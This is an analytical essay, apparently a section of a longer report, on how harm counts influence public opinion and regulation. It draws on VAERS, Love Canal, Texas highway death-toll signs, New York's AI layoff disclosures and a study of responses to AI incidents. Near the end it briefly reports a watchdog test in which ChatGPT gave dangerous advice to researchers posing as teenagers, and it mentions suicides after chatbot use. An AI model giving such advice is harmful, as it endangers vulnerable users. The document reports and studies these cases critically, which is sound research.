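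New York already asks employers about automation when they report large layoffs. Employers with at least 50 full-time staff must warn the state before a large layoff, which SHRM's *NY proposes AI layoff disclosure rule under WARN Act* defines as one affecting 250 full-time employees, or 25 if they make up a third of the staff at one site. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the change in January 2025, and since that March the form has included a question on whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick the box must name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

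In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none of them blamed AI or automation. *New York requires companies to disclose AI role in mass layoffs* lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among them. If each company had a chance *p* of truthfully ticking the box, the chance that none of 160 would do so is

(1 − *p*)^160

If 1% of companies blamed AI, the chance of an empty column would be about one in five, so finding one would not be very surprising. At 5%, AI's share of the job cuts Challenger recorded in 2025, the chance would be about one in 3,700. The comparison is loose, because a few large companies account for many of Challenger's AI cuts, so the share of companies that blame AI must be smaller than the share of jobs. Still, some employers are probably more willing to attribute cuts to AI when speaking to investors than on a government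 form.

The form's question is also harder to answer than the one in the federal order on car crashes. A carmaker has to report whether the system was on in the 30 seconds before impact, which the car often records, while a New York employer has to judge what caused a decision. A factual question, such as whether the company had introduced AI for the same tasks in the past year, would be harder to dodge, though it would also count layoffs that AI didn't cause. New York legislators have proposed going further by requiring companies to estimate each year how many posts they leave unfilled because of automation, and by making state grants and tax benefits depend on compliance.

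## How counts change opinion and policy

Politicians repeat job-loss totals because they expect the numbers to persuade people. Experiments suggest that a count's effect depends heavily on how it is presented. One count made people slightly more willing to use a vaccine, but the effect disappeared once they read the cases behind it. Another count, displayed above Texas highways, seems to have caused crashes.

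### Availability cascades

The best-known theory of how a reported harm turns into a law starts from the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this habit feeds on itself when people talk to each other:

1. A striking event gives people an example that is easy to remember.
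2. People who know little about the risk adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. This is an *informational cascade*.
3. People with doubts keep quiet or join in, because they want approval and fear blame. This is a *reputational cascade*.
4. With the doubters silent, reporters and officials hear mostly alarm, and their response gives everyone more examples to remember.
5. Politicians act on the alarm, whether or not the evidence supports it.

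In an *availability cascade*, repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. People who try to start one are called *availability entrepreneurs*. Someone who runs a death tracker can fit that description well, since every increase in the total gives reporters a reason to return to the story.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a dump where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read alarming stories in the local paper and began organising her neighbours. She urged them to report every possible symptom to doctors and officials, even an increase from three pimples to five. A count of those reports would have risen whether or not the chemicals were making people ill. The authorities moved 239 families out that year and ordered about 700 more to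 be relocated in 1980. Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites over five years. The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting such a law before the news coverage, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage. They add that later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents.

Publicity can also inflate an existing count. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a since-discredited paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. *Claims of vaccine side effects in VAERS can offer insight into vaccine hesitancy*, an article by researchers in Piedmont Exedra, found that American reports of harm from the vaccine rose along with negative news about it. A campaigner could then have cited the extra reports as new evidence against the vaccine, even though the news coverage had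 prompted them.

### When the alarm is right

A common objection to the theory is that it treats justified alarm as a mistake. Kuran and Sunstein do say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. But the three cases they describe at length all appear under the heading "Costly Availability Errors", so a reader will remember the errors much more easily than the successes. (They admit in a footnote that they are exploiting the reader's own reliance on availability.)

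We can't use the theory during a scare to judge whether people are right to be afraid. In July 1999 the alarm over RotaShield also rested on a handful of frightening cases, and later studies confirmed the danger. Even the Love Canal case is less clear than it looked in 1999. A 2011 follow-up by New York's health department found more premature births than expected among women who had lived in the area before the evacuation.

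In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) raise another objection to Sunstein's approach, which is that experts who add up costs and benefits leave out people's disagreements about how society should work. Those disagreements, for instance over how far to restrain business, are part of why people disagree about risks. They concede that leaving them out may be the best argument for relying on experts, because it keeps the law out of fights over whose way of life it endorses. Kahan and colleagues would still prefer procedures that take people's values seriously as well as the evidence.

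Kuran and Sunstein's remedies include expert review of the science, cost-benefit analysis and a government website about risks. These would help most with harms that scientists have already studied. Chatbot companies hold most of the evidence about suicides after chatbot use, so there would be very little to put on the website about them.

### One victim or many

Psychologists have found that people often care more about one person than about a large number of people. In the best-known experiment, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A group that read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story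 cut donations by 40%.

Giving victims' names and showing their faces may evoke less compassion when there are several victims. *Compassion Fade*, a paper on charitable giving, describes an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people could help pay for treatment for either one sick child or eight. The total needed was the same in both cases. People reported more distress and compassion for the single child, even when the researchers had also identified each of the eight.

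Large totals have a related problem. Each extra death seems to matter less as the total grows, an effect psychologists call *psychophysical numbing*. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. When it killed 290,000, the median was 100,000, about 11 times as many lives for the same grant. By the same logic, a tracker with a small total has an advantage in getting attention. Eight more deaths would have raised LLMDeathCount's total of 23 by about a third, but would raise America's annual road deaths by about 0.02%.

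The findings about single victims have not held up well. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference between responses to the girl and responses to the statistics. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) tested donations, volunteering and support for policies, and found that one victim had no more effect than many. In several studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), identifying a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood preferred identified victims but people in a good mood did not.

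So a single story probably changes people's feelings more reliably than their actions. It may influence a senator who has to answer a bereaved father in public more than a volunteer deciding what to do with $5, but we can't tell from these experiments.

### Reading the cases behind a vaccine count

Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2016) tested a real count in *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used to increase vaccine acceptance*. They hoped that openness about VAERS would reassure people by showing how few serious reports there were and how hard officials looked for them.

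They randomly divided 1,259 adults into three groups. Everyone read the government's two-page leaflet on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. The second group also read an explanation of VAERS and a summary of the serious reports from 2013: 24 disabilities and seven deaths, out of about 10 million vaccinations. The third group read all of that plus the full report on each case. The Communication Initiative's summary of the experiment gives the share in each group who said they would have a 12-year-old vaccinated:

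| What people read | Would vaccinate |
| --- | --- |
| Leaflet | 73% |
| Leaflet and VAERS summary | 78% |
| Leaflet, VAERS summary and full reports | 61% |

Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention followed the same pattern. The 17-point fall between the last two groups is far too large to be chance. The five-point rise is less certain because, with about 420 people in each group, a difference of up to six points could easily be luck. However, Scherer and colleagues also found higher acceptance with the summary.

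The third group mostly didn't believe that the vaccine had killed these people. About 40% thought it had caused none of the seven deaths, and only 2% thought it had caused all seven. The group's willingness to vaccinate fell anyway. The drop wasn't mainly among people who already distrusted the vaccine, which counts against the first explanation the researchers considered, that people had read their existing views into the reports. Vivid detail may have made the deaths hard to forget, or the medical jargon may have left people less certain. The experiment can't separate those two explanations, and it measured what people said they would do, not whether any child got the vaccine.

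Scherer's summary also differs from what most people see online. It listed seven deaths alongside 10 million vaccinations, while a site like OpenVAERS displays tens of thousands of reported deaths without the number of vaccinations. The experiment therefore supports publishing a count with the number of exposures, but gives no reason to think that a total alone would reassure anyone.

Jamieson, Jamieson and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination*, examined a random sample of web pages that mentioned the VAERS database between March 2020 and April 2023. Of the 92 pages still online, 77 claimed or assumed that vaccines were unsafe, though this count included pages that merely listed reports. Only 24 described the data accurately, and half of those were fact-checks.

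Jamieson and colleagues also asked Americans whether anyone had confirmed that COVID-19 vaccines caused the deaths reported to VAERS. Between January and August 2022, the share who wrongly said yes rose from 7% to 10%, and the share who correctly said no rose from 19% to 27%. The other 63% still weren't sure. More attention to the database seems to have informed some people and misled others. In April, 55% of the people who thought the deaths were confirmed also believed that the vaccines had killed thousands of Americans. Misreading VAERS may not have caused that belief, since someone who already thinks vaccines are deadly will readily assume that the deaths are confirmed.

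Opinion can also move in the opposite direction from the count. *Trends in Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Safety Concerns and Adverse Event Reporting* compares the two for the HPV vaccine. Between 2015 and 2018, reports to VAERS per dose distributed fell by about a third, while the share of parents who gave safety as their main reason for refusing the vaccine rose from 13% to 23%.

### Death tolls on Texas highway signs

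Many American states display the year's road deaths on electronic signs above highways to encourage drivers to take more care. It is hard to tell whether this works, because most states show the death toll when they have no more urgent message, such as a warning of a crash ahead, and the roads are already safer than usual at those times.

Texas is an exception. Since August 2012 it has shown messages such as "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads" in only one week a month, the week before its transport commission meets. In *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2020; final version in *Science*, 2022), Hall and Madsen used this schedule to measure how the messages affect crashes. They counted crashes on the stretch of road after each of nearly 900 signs. For each stretch, they compared an hour in the campaign week, such as 2pm to 3pm on Thursday, with the same hour on the month's other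 Thursdays. They then checked whether the gap had existed before the campaign began.

In the 2020 version, crashes in the 10 kilometres after a sign rose by 1.36% in campaign weeks. But signs often displayed something else during those weeks, which dilutes the result. Hall and Madsen corrected for this with a method that amounts to a division:

effect of the message = rise in crashes in campaign weeks ÷ rise in the share of time the message was on display

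If the campaign week raised that share by 30 percentage points, for example, a 1.36% rise in crashes would imply an effect of about 4.5% while the message was displayed. The 2020 version gives 4.5% to 7.9%, and the *Science* article reports 4.5%. Hall and Madsen estimate that the signs cause 2,600 extra crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas.

They think the number distracts drivers at moments when they need to concentrate. Several details fit:

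- The effect grew with the number on the sign. It was worst in January, just before the count restarts in February.
- It was concentrated on busy and complicated stretches of road.
- Crashes between vehicles increased, but crashes involving a single vehicle did not. A briefly distracted driver is more likely to drift into another lane than to leave the road.
- When the number was in the lowest quarter of its range, the message seemed to reduce crashes.

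The week before a commission meeting might be more dangerous for some other reason. Two good checks count against this. Hall and Madsen found no increase on the roads leading up to the signs, where drivers hadn't yet seen the message, and none in the same weeks before the campaign started. But the 2020 version also reports that crashes across the whole state rose by 2.0% in campaign weeks, more than the 1.36% near the signs. Distraction at the signs can't easily explain a larger rise statewide, because most of the state's roads are out of sight of them. The two figures come from different calculations, so the difference may mean little, but it leaves some room for another cause.

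A trial that chose the weeks at random would be more convincing. Madsen told The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, that he and Hall had written to all 28 states that post death tolls to propose further research, and none had replied. He also said that safety messages without a death toll seemed to have little effect. In U of T News' *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find* (2022), Hall called stopping the campaigns a low-cost way to improve safety.

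The study is about people reading a number while driving on a highway, so it provides very little evidence about how people respond to a death toll they read at a desk. It does show that officials in more than half the states adopted a public count because they assumed it would save lives, and that for years none of them properly tested that assumption.

### Why people trust numbers

A volunteer who says "this has happened 65 times" has more influence than one who says "this keeps happening", even if both have read the same news stories. Historians and sociologists have tried to explain why.

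Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict numerical rules when outsiders don't trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed detailed rules for weighing the costs and benefits of dams because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept attacking its decisions. French state engineers, whom fewer people could challenge, relied more on their own discretion. A number seems fair because anyone who follows the same rules should get the same answer, whatever result they want.

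Porter's argument helps explain why campaigners with little power want a count, and why they advertise a "conservative" method. It also suggests that a count is weakest when the tracker hasn't published its inclusion criteria, because readers still have to trust its keepers' judgement.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens study *commensuration*, which means measuring different things on a single scale. It makes things easy to compare by discarding most of their differences. The AI Incident Database does this when it counts the Dutch benefits scandal and a botched graduation ceremony as one incident each. Espeland and Stevens add that a number gains authority as more people depend on it. Once an annual report has charted a total for several years, its publishers have a reason to defend the series, and changing the definition becomes difficult even if it is a poor one.

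Espeland has also shown, with Michael Sauder, that people change their behaviour when someone measures them. American law schools, for example, changed their admissions and spending to rise in magazine rankings. Companies are likely to respond to harm counts in the same way. An employer that wants to stay off a list of AI layoffs can leave posts unfilled or call the cuts a reorganisation.

In a 2014 article, Isabelle Bruno, Emmanuel Didier and Tommaso Vitale called activists' use of statistics *statactivism*. Some activists show how officials produce a misleading figure. Others count what the state has not counted, which exposes the omission and gives scattered victims a common category. In 2015 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* each began counting people killed by American police, because the FBI relied on voluntary reports that missed about half the deaths. The FBI's director called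 it embarrassing that newspapers had better figures. In 2019 the bureau began collecting national data on police use of force, although departments can still decline to take part.

Activists who publish counts of harm borrow the authority of official statistics, so opponents can hold them to the same standards. A memorial with 40 names is hard to attack, but if its organisers announce "40 deaths caused by chatbots", a company can ask how they know that chatbots caused the deaths.

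### Four routes from a count to a rule

A count can lead to a law or regulation in at least four ways, and each asks something different of the number.

| Route | What the count needs to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It puts an issue on the agenda | The problem is large or growing | International reports put the AI Incident Database's totals in front of officials |
| It triggers a formal investigation | Several cases share an unusual pattern | Reports of blocked bowels led to the studies that ended RotaShield |
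| It serves as evidence in court | The company knew of similar cases | In the Florida Tesla trial, data from the car itself mattered far more than any total |
| Mandatory reporting replaces it | Outsiders are missing many cases | A parents' list of driveway deaths preceded a federal count |

It is easy to claim that a count put an issue on the political agenda, but hard to prove. John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people in Washington about how issues reach the government's attention, found that a worsening statistic was seldom enough. It usually needed a dramatic event to make people notice, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment. Even a loose count can help put an issue on the agenda, because a politician who only wants a hearing doesn't have to establish what caused each case.

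Investigators need fewer cases but more detail about each one. They also need the power to demand records. They are more likely to have that power when investigating vaccines and cars than chatbots, so similar patterns lead to action more often for vaccines and cars.

In court, a list of other cases rarely proves that a product injured the plaintiff, but it can help show that the company had been warned. American judges usually allow evidence of earlier accidents only if they closely resemble the one on trial, so a lawyer can't just present a tracker's total. The US Supreme Court considered a related question in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors sued the maker of a cold remedy because it hadn't told them about reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that there were too few reports to be statistically significant. The justices unanimously refused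 to make statistical significance the test, because doctors and regulators often act on evidence that doesn't meet it. But they added that the mere existence of some reports wouldn't be enough.

Mandatory reporting finds more cases than the original list and no longer depends on what journalists cover, so it can look like a complete success to the people who kept that list. However, the total will jump when the law takes effect, even if nothing has become more dangerous. The new reports may also be confidential, so a better count that campaigners aren't allowed to see could replace the poor public one.

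### Responses to 9,705 AI incidents

If publicity leads to action, news reports of AI incidents should describe some of it. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They took one article for each entry and used a language model to extract any actions that companies, courts, regulators or others reportedly took afterwards.

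The model found a response in 6,902 articles, or 71%. The team then used it to sort nearly all of these into 32 types, with up to five types per entry. The ranges below cover the three databases.

| Reported response | Share of entries with a sorted response |
| --- | --- |
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
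| Compensation, or limits on selling the product | 13–16% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3–4% |

The model sorted entries reasonably consistently. On a sample of 300 entries, it agreed with each of two human readers more closely than the readers agreed with each other. It was less reliable at extracting statements. In a separate check of 375 statements, 87% were faithful to the article, and most of the others had dropped a qualification such as "allegedly".

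These results can't show that publicity caused the responses, because every incident in the study had been in the news and there are no unpublicised incidents for comparison. Perhaps 71% of unreported failures also lead to some response, such as an engineer fixing the fault. A response can also cause the publicity, since newspapers often cover an incident because of a lawsuit. That would help explain why legal action is so common in the table.

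A response that follows publicity may have another cause. One entry concerns a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to researchers posing as teenagers. The article also mentions that OpenAI had changed how the chatbot handles personal problems, but Popchanovska and colleagues point out that the company was responding to earlier and broader criticism, not to that test.

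The study also does not show whether the responses worked. The team recorded promises as well as completed actions and did not check whether anyone kept the promises. For the AI Incident Database, they used the first report linked to each incident, which will often have appeared before any court or regulator acted. Denial is probably more common than 3–4%, since a company that says nothing rarely makes the news.

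The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympics or another big news event. The Olympics don't change how deadly a disaster is, so the difference most likely came from the lack of coverage. Researchers could test the effect of publicity on AI incidents in the same way, by comparing what companies and regulators had done a year after similar failures in busy and quiet news weeks.
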